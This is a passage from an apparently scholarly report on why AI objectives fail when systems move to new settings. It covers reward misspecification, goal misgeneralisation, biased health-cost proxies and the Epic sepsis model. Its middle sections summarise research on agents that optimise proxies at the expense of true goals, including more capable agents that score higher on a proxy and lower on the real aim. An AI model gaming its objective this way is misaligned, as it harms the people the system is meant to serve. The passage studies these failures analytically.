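The referral tool measures the right thing badly. An objective can also measure some things well and omit others that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this case, in which people care about L attributes of the world but the objective includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

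Their example is a recommender system, which chooses what users of a website see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the objective includes only those two.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total of 16. To increase its objective, it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement. When all four attributes are at 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the objective can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

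Suppose instead that regulators in the system's home country prevent diversity and well-being from falling below 5. The system, with the same objective, then has to stop at the best possible point. Its designers could reasonably conclude that the objective works without realising that it works because of the regulators. If they move the system to a country without such rules, nothing stops it at 20. The paper's example doesn't include regulators, but adding them shows how a gap can make an incomplete objective harmful.

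Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Another of their results assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, the system will end up below any given level of value, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

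These theorems apply to a fixed objective and a system that never stops optimising. Companies adjust their recommenders constantly, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can help. Each step can be an improvement if people keep updating the objective to cover what currently matters most, and if the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can react. The theorems also do not show how long a real system would take to pass its best point, or whether any particular system has already passed it.

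### Reading an objective in the light of its origins

If an objective is reliable only in the setting for which somebody wrote it, a system could treat it as evidence of what that person wanted instead of as a final instruction. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how. They study agents that maximise a reward, a score that the designer attaches to different situations. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training setting. By Bayes' rule,

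P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward),

with all the probabilities on the right worked out for the training setting.

In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain lava, which she forgot to consider. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it. Another robot considers that the training map had no lava, so Alice would have seen the same behaviour whether or not her reward penalised it. Leaving lava out of the reward therefore doesn't show that she was indifferent to it. This robot considers a range of rewards that Alice could have meant, plans for the worst of them, and goes round the lava.

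In another version, two sensors give matching readings for every type of terrain in training but different readings for lava. The robot heads for a target that both sensors identify. A referral tool could apply the same principle, although this is an extrapolation. In the city, "refer the patient with the highest costs" and "refer the sickest patient" lead to identical referrals, so the designers' choice of cost is no evidence that they cared more about cost than need. When the rules give different answers, as they do for Ruth and Daniel, the tool should ask a doctor. It could do this only if it had a measure of need other than cost.

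The experiments used small simulated maps and simple rewards in which each feature has a fixed weight. The robots did worse when they first had to classify the terrain, because they sometimes mistook lava for the target. A robot that plans for the worst by avoiding everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold.

Another limitation matters more for transferred systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as well-meaning and prone to unsystematic mistakes. In research on design-reality gaps, the mistakes are systematic because designers from the same place tend to share assumptions. If Masiero is right about Kerala, the designers' choices also served a government facing an election, so a system that treated those choices as evidence of what applicants wanted would have reached the wrong conclusion.

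A later method, from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), depends less on one setting because it combines separate rewards that designers write for each of several environments. If one of those environments had been a remote district, designers might have noticed the problem with cost before anyone deployed the referral tool. But someone would still have had to think of including that district.

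### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that cannot cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI objective to a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and trying would be too expensive. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

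Contracts between people work despite missing terms because communities fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but if a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it because she knows that others would blame her for breaking it and perhaps make her pay. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

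The missing terms differ from place to place. If the boxes contain equipment for injured patients, nobody may care about the vase, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients may want the robot to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can learn how the community around them would judge an action, rather than machines with one community's norms built in.

This offers another explanation of why an objective can fail after a system moves to a new setting. Staff in the original setting may have supplied terms that the designers left out. The North American nurses followed such an unwritten term when they treated a patient in crisis before doing the paperwork. When a company sells its software abroad, the buyer gets the written objective but not those staff. This reading combines the two literatures, since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not discuss transferred systems.

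Their central proposal is a conjecture, and they did not build such a machine. They want AI to predict a community's judgements "whatever its content", which would include unjust ones, and they only partly address this difficulty. In a district where people with power think it normal that remote villages get less care, a tool that learned local norms might classify passing over Ruth as acceptable.

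Contracts sometimes leave terms open on purpose, so that the parties can settle them once they know more. The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a similar choice in AI. Designers can build the relative costs of different errors into training, or they can train a model to give accurate probabilities and let users apply the costs afterwards. With the second approach, a user should act when the probability is at least

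cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Two clinics can use the same model but need different thresholds for referral. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless referral, a clinic should refer patients whose probability of illness is at least 20%. Where a referral means a long and expensive journey, a needless one may be half as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 33%.

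Gans proves that the second approach is at least as good for any such decision, provided that building in the costs makes extra information less valuable during training. He notes that this condition can fail for common ways of weighting errors. The advantage can also disappear if users find the rule too hard to apply, which is a use gap. The approach also doesn't change the choice of outcome, so accurate probabilities of high cost would not have helped Ruth at any threshold.

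### When the objective is right and the system learns another

A system may also pursue the wrong goal even though its designers wrote the right objective, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it even as its own score fell further below zero.

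The agent could still find its way around obstacles, so it had not lost its skills. By contrast, it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. Getting stuck would usually have scored about zero, so competently pursuing the wrong goal was the worse failure.

Goal misgeneralisation and a misspecified objective can look alike from outside, because in both cases a capable system does something nobody wanted. The difference shows in the system's score on the objective it was given. The agent that followed the wrong bot scored terribly, whereas a perfect cost predictor that refers Daniel has a perfect score. The two problems also need different remedies. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on short games, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields when the monsters had gone.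 Training on longer games, which included periods without monsters, fixed this. In the notation used earlier, this loss belongs to the second bracket, so suitable new training can remove it. Such training would not change the referral tool.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both faults. A transferred system is a likely place for this, because its new users may not have chosen its objective or seen its training data. Most of the examples from Shah and colleagues come from small simulated worlds, so they show that goal misgeneralisation happens but not how often it affects deployed systems.

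### Why strong optimisation raises the stakes

People often abandon an information system that does not fit, as the British hospital did with its expert system for coloscopy. They have less reason to abandon a system with a misspecified objective, because its forecasts are accurate and the chosen measure keeps improving. A system without an optimiser can also stay in use despite a poor fit, as Kerala's ration card software did, with staff using it daily while applicants went on waiting. But an optimiser, unlike that software, keeps pushing towards a target for as long as it runs.

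The model may also change the data it learns from. If Daniel gets the extra nursing, his recorded cost may rise from 6 to 9, while Ruth's stays at 4. The difference between them will then be even larger in the data for the next round of retraining. Although each step is accurate, it makes the clinic less likely to refer someone like Ruth.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harms from incompetence from harms from "misdirected competence". Most of the failures in the literature on design-reality gaps come from incompetence, and better technology or training would have reduced them. But when the objective is misspecified, better technology can make matters worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal than less capable ones. *The Alignment Problem from a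 Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a system with a biased picture of what is good will pursue the wrong thing more competently if it gets better at planning.

Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, usually describes this kind of pressure within one setting. In Pearl and Bareinboim's medical example, if a trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers will rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol, and the trial's results may no longer apply as they stand. The referral tool failed without such pressure, simply because it was moved to a new setting, and a strong optimiser in a new setting has both problems.

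The most ambitious recent theory is by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer writes an objective that scores outcomes, without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the objective. This resembles a transferred system, though Marklund and colleagues do not use that term. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must contain to be safe, and they prove that

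information in bits ≥ (1 / a) × K.

Here a is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. K grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer needs to identify enough acceptable outcomes that some remain possible when the environment rules others out. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

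This result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, knowing the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other, which is plainly untrue of human wishes. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The result also assumes that the designer cannot correct the objective later. Marklund and colleagues say that their theory leaves open what happens with systems that stop learning before deployment, as many do. A referral tool is further still from the model, because it can only rank patients.

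They also prove that even an objective with very little information in it can do some good if the agent optimises only weakly, staying close to harmless default behaviour. The theorem establishes that a suitable level of optimisation exists but does not show how to find it for a real system.

An agent with a misspecified objective may still be worth deploying. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, compares an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed one. An agent that falls short of the best possible result may still do better than that baseline. If it does worse, it is harmful, but it is catastrophic only if it undoes a large part of what people had already achieved. Suppose the clinic's list has Ruth, Daniel and eight healthier patients, each with a need of 1 and full access to care. Without the tool, the clinic would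 draw lots, and the average need of the person chosen would be 2.2. The tool always picks Daniel, whose need is 6, so it does much better than a lottery even though it never picks Ruth, the sickest patient.

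## What assumptions does an AI objective carry?

The referral tool that passed over Ruth is a simplified version of real software. American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see what its builders had trained it to predict.

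### Health cost in place of health need

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. It does not use race. Patients who score above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the patient's doctor gets a prompt to consider the programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Yet the cost forecasts were about equally good for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so anyone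 who checked the algorithm against its own target would have found little wrong.

The explanation is the same as for Ruth. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, work and childcare, on Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and on how doctors treat them, but their own data do not separate these causes. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

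They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model's target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
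| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three targets, and each model predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients at the top of the list nearly doubles depending on which target the developer chooses.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

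Cost was a respectable choice of target. The programmes exist partly to save money, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The industry's standard test therefore could not show whether cost was a suitable target, which was the assumption that most needed testing.

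After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were planning to include such improvements in a later version. According to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms.

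From the beginning, the assumption that spending follows need was less true for some of the patients this algorithm was meant to serve. The case is therefore strong evidence of how a proxy can fail when conditions differ between people. It is not evidence that transferring a system causes such failures, because nobody had moved the algorithm from one country to another.

### The parts of an objective

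The target was only one of the choices built into the algorithm. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides the formulation of a prediction problem into three decisions: the target, the inputs and the "prediction universe", or the cases the model covers. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, divide it into scope, data, use and an operational definition. The table below combines parts of both and adds the weight given to errors and the ranking of values. Its last column links each part to one of Heeks's seven dimensions. These links are inferred and do not come from either source.

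| Part of the objective | In the health algorithm | What it takes for granted | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Total cost of care next year | Spending reflects need equally well for everybody | Information |
| Source of the labels | Insurance claims | People who need care seek it, get it and generate a bill | Processes |
| Cost of errors, and threshold | Automatic selection above the 97th percentile | About 3% is the right share of patients to select | Other resources |
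| Population | Patients in a national training set | Local patients use health care in the same way | Information |
| Actions available | A place in a care programme | The programme exists, and the neediest benefit most | Management systems and structures |
| Ranking of values | Saving money and relieving illness share one score | The two aims rarely conflict | Objectives and values |

The population doesn't fit well into Heeks's list, because the list describes an organisation and its staff more than the people in its records. The table has no row for technology or staffing, because old computers or untrained staff are more likely to cause a use gap or a prediction gap than to make the objective wrong. There are exceptions, such as when untrained staff supply the labels.

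A threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. Under the rule that Gans analyses, a tool that flags patients at a 10% probability of illness treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, which will not suit every clinic. A percentile cutoff instead selects the same share of patients everywhere, so someone who qualifies at one hospital may miss out at another where the other patients are sicker.

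The row on actions contains an easily overlooked assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. A health system wants to know who would benefit most, which is a question about cause and effect. As Obermeyer and colleagues explain, this assumption lets health systems answer it by predicting who has the greatest needs. But if a local programme is a monthly phone call from a nurse, the sickest patients may gain less from it than moderately ill patients.

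Tal (2023) describes a related fault in medical AI called "target specification bias". It arises when the outcome a model predicts differs from the one decision makers mean, often for much the same reason as in the child welfare example. Tal argues that the bias remains no matter how good the data are, and makes a tool look more accurate than it is.

Values enter an objective most visibly when an organisation has two competing aims. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss American universities that predict how applicants will respond to a discount on their fees. In a calculation they quote, a $20,000 scholarship could pay one poor student's full fees for a year. Split into four $5,000 awards, it could instead attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. With a different objective, the same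 kind of model could help a university find the most diverse group of students likely to graduate.

Values can also enter an objective through a definition. Newman-Griffis and colleagues sketch AI tools for two uses, setting priorities in health care and reviewing evidence for disability benefits, under three definitions of disability. A designer who follows the medical model would search a claimant's records for diagnoses and impairments. Under the social model, which locates much of disability in a person's surroundings, the designer would look for limits on what the person can do and for barriers in the environment. Under a third, relational model, the designer would look for the support the person needs. The stated goal and the records are the same in all three cases. These are thought experiments, but they suggest how a benefits tool could carry one country's definition of disability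 into another without anyone choosing to adopt it.

### From a goal to a measurement

Social scientists have long worked on the step from what people care about to what a computer can record. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call something that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty or good teaching, a "construct". Its "operationalisation" is the rule for inferring it from things people can observe. A proxy is a simple operationalisation, and every operationalisation rests on assumptions.

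Even height needs some. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and whether standing height is relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. The measurement then has an error:

recorded height = true height + error.

If errors in measuring height are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men by more. Collecting more profiles does not remove that error, because it is systematic and depends on who is reporting. Using health costs to measure need introduces the same kind of error.

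Some of these assumptions are very small. Britain's Universal Credit system, which pays welfare benefits, measured a claimant's income over one-month periods starting from the date the person applied. Its designers assumed that each period would contain one payday. But according to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach quote, someone with a salary of £1,000 a month might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both dates fell in one period, the system recorded an income of £2,000 and reduced the benefit.

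Other assumptions are much broader. Many American school districts use software that infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One widely used model treats a pupil's score as the result of the pupil's present and past teachers, plus random error, and has no term for private tutoring. In a district where many parents pay for tutors, the model would credit schoolteachers with the tutors' work. Jacobs and Wallach list the model's assumptions, but this example is an extrapolation from them.

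They argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, which makes a mismatch hard to notice. Names probably contribute to this. The health algorithm's output was called a risk score, so doctors had no reason to think it predicted costs. Testing may not reveal the mismatch either. Passi and Barocas point out that developers usually take their test data from the same source as their training data. If arrests stand in for crime in both, a model that reproduces police biases will look accurate.

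The labels may now come from another AI system. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge the quality of other models' output. Whatever these judges rate highly becomes part of the objective of any system trained on their ratings.

### How teams settle on a target

Passi and Barocas studied how people make these choices in practice. They drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and followed a project on special financing for car loans. They found that the definition of the problem was always open to negotiation, and that people rarely considered ethics explicitly when settling it.

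CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted description of a data-mining project, begins with understanding the business goal and converting it into a technical problem, but gives little guidance on how to do the conversion. Passi and Barocas describe a less tidy process, in which the goal determines which data a team looks for and the data it can get also change the goal. For example, an employer may want personable sales staff but find sales figures much easier to obtain than data on personability. The task then becomes predicting applicants' sales, and "good employee" comes to mean someone with high predicted sales.

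One company's example cannot show how common this is, but medical research offers more examples. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a selection of ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, on AI tools that use the free text of patient records to support clinical decisions. The reviewers worked out from each paper's stated clinical goal what the tool ought to predict, then compared this with what it did predict. The two did not match in three of the ten papers.

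One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority criteria. Too few past decisions followed the criteria, and relabelling the rest would have taken too much work, so the team trained its model on decisions that did not always follow them. Another team wanted to catch depression that doctors miss in cancer patients, but in its data a patient with missed depression counted as not depressed. A model that matched these labels perfectly would repeat every missed diagnosis. A third team wanted to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain. It had no records of whether treatments had worked, so its model predicts which referral a patient would have received anyway.

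All three teams knew about the problem and discussed it in their papers, but continued because the data could support other goals. They had hoped to make decisions both better and faster, and could still hope to make them faster, since automatic sorting might save time even if it made decisions no better. The back pain team could still test whether adding text from referral letters improved its predictions, because that comparison needed only a consistent target. And a paper can be useful to research without producing a useful tool.

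The limitations then became hard to see. The abstract of the back pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model cannot do. The summaries of the other two papers were accurate but omitted the fact that mattered most to a hospital. A later team or a buyer who read only the summary would adopt the assumption without seeing the warning.

This is better evidence that developers set a mismatch aside than that they forget it. Kernahan and colleagues did not study the tools in use, and they note that ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is. They could also find only the mismatches that were visible in the papers, so some of the other seven tools may have had one too.

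### Design choices and workplace incidents

In a much larger study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to connect design choices with actual harm. They started with 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and used the language model GPT-5 to pick out 286 incidents that had happened at work. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers how an AI system should behave in 171 work tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as fast versus explainable and imaginative versus practical.

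Of the incidents, 214 involved at least one of these tasks. For each task in each incident, the language model judged from the news reports whether the system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. By this method, a mismatch with workers' wishes contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84%).

Because an incident can involve several tasks, there were 378 task-level mismatches. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed a mismatch to developers if the developers in the survey had preferred the trait that workers did not want. 293 of the 378 mismatches (78%) met this criterion, although the paper gives the percentage as 73.6%.

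In one incident, software in Amazon's Flex programme dismissed delivery drivers based mainly on their punctuality. Drivers lost their work because of traffic, bad weather or difficult routes. The study classes this as a case of a fast system being used where human resources staff needed an explainable one. Punctuality also looks like a faulty proxy, since it measures a driver's effort only where routes and traffic are similar. Explaining each dismissal would have made that fault easier to spot but would not have removed it.

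The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers surveyed a general sample of developers in the United States and did not ask the people who built the systems in the incidents what they had intended. A language model inferred the cause of each incident from news reports. Two researchers checked samples of its output and mostly agreed with it, but for two of the three steps they had revised the instructions and retested them on the same 100 incidents. The study also has no comparison group, and systems that never made the news may have had just as many unwanted traits.

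The categories are also broad enough to fit most failures. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and nearly any mistake could count as a lack of precision. Heeks's seven dimensions have the same weakness.

The survey itself is more convincing. Developers tended to favour speed and simplicity in tasks where workers wanted precision or an explanation, which is a design-reality gap in objectives and values. The developers may still have known what workers wanted. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues point to pressure from employers, and quote an Amazon engineer who said that the benefits of Flex far outweighed "the collateral damage". As in Kerala, the people who chose the design may have been aware of the harm.

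### Deep and shallow inscription

In his 2002 working paper, Heeks distinguishes deeply inscribed technologies, which contain many of these assumptions about the people and work around them, from shallowly inscribed ones, which contain few. A word processor is shallowly inscribed. It requires someone who can type, but it works as well for care plans as for other documents. The American nursing software that British hospitals bought, with its built-in care plans, was deeply inscribed.

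Heeks adds that the explicit components of a design, such as the type of computer, are fairly easy to change. Implicit ones, such as a belief about how managers make decisions, are much harder, partly because few people know they are there.

Any placement of AI systems on this scale is an inference. A fixed risk score is deeply inscribed because it depends on every choice in the table above, though it appears shallow because staff can use or ignore it. Its threshold is explicit, and a hospital can move it from the 97th percentile to the 95th without changing the model. The target is implicit, because a doctor can't tell from a score of 97 that it refers to money.

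An implicit component is sometimes technically easy to change. Once Obermeyer and colleagues had identified the target as the problem, they could replace it while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The problem had been hard to find because the standard test rewarded accurate cost prediction and few people outside the manufacturer could see the target. A hospital that buys a score usually has neither the access nor the records to repeat the study.

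A language model that follows written instructions, or prompts, seems closer to the word processor. A clinic can ask it to rank patients by need instead of cost. This part of the objective is explicit, and the clinic can reword it a minute later. But the model's developers trained it on text from many other places and on judgements about which answers are good, and the clinic cannot inspect those judgements or easily undo them. If the prompt does not define need, the model will apply a definition it learned in training.

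The choice of task is therefore shallowly inscribed in such a model, while the standard for doing it well is inscribed more deeply. Rewriting the prompt also helps only if the clinic knows what to correct. Staff who have never noticed that distant patients get less care may ask the model which patients will cost the most next year.

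## What happened when medical AI was moved?

Medicine has some of the best-documented transfers of AI because hospitals keep detailed records that researchers can use to check a system's output. This section covers four very different technologies: an American sepsis alarm, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, Google's eye-screening software in Thailand, and a language model that reviews clinicians' notes in Nairobi. The sepsis alarm provides the strongest evidence of a misspecified objective. The Thai and Kenyan systems had mostly use gaps, and how to classify IBM's system depends on what one thinks it was for.

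### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise early on. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software, released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed it on data from three health care organisations, so almost all the hospitals using it were relying on a model built from other organisations' data.

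The problem began with the label, the recorded outcome the model learned to predict. IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped test the model, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases.

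Hospitals wanted a warning of sepsis that their staff had not yet noticed, but Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that staff did notice. Even if it predicted those cases perfectly, it would give no warning about patients whose sepsis staff were going to miss. It could still be useful if it gave staff a few hours' notice of the other cases. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

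*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports how Epic's model performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the data used to develop it. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

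Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The Michigan team had used a definition closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, the public health insurer. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore came from using a different definition, and would probably have appeared at the three original organisations too.

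In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how far the model depended on clinicians. They calculated its accuracy three times for 77,582 hospital stays, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
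| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The model did no better than chance when Kamran and colleagues counted only its scores from before those orders, so most of its apparent accuracy came from patients whom staff had already recognised.

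The drop may reflect both the wrong label and the lack of information early in a patient's stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15 over the same step, so lack of early information probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

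The model's predictive performance also varied between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. When researchers later applied one definition of sepsis at four health systems, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences in the definition cannot explain that range, but sepsis may be harder to predict in some hospitals' patients.

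### A new version with a new target

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems, all of which had trained the new version locally. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran unseen. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old one at every site.

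Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds after local training. To catch 60% of septic patients, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert at a score of 14, compared with 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer of its septic patients using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms using Michigan's.

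False alarms are common even with a suitable threshold. According to the study's figures, about 41 of every 1,000 Michigan patients develop sepsis. A threshold of 14 flags 25 of them and about 163 of the 959 who do not, so only 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis. A hospital cannot directly use Gans's rule to weigh these false alarms against missed cases, because the rule needs a true probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk.

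The new target still depends on what clinicians do. In Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treats count as not having it. This is the decision dependency that Zhang and Coston describe, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves such patients out. The new version's good results are therefore little evidence of how it performs in the cases where an alarm would matter most.

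The new version seems to depend much less on clinicians having already acted. When Wong and colleagues compared it with the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. This figure did not fall when they discarded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate test.

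Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Official reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The largest group is about two and a half times the size of the smallest, even though the patients, hospitals and model are the same. A hospital therefore has to decide what it wants an alarm for before it can judge the alarm's accuracy. None of these definitions was written to identify the best moment to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) bases the finding in its title on a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres.

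By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues quote. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. Neither of the two 2026 studies tested whether the new version saves lives.

### Watson for Oncology

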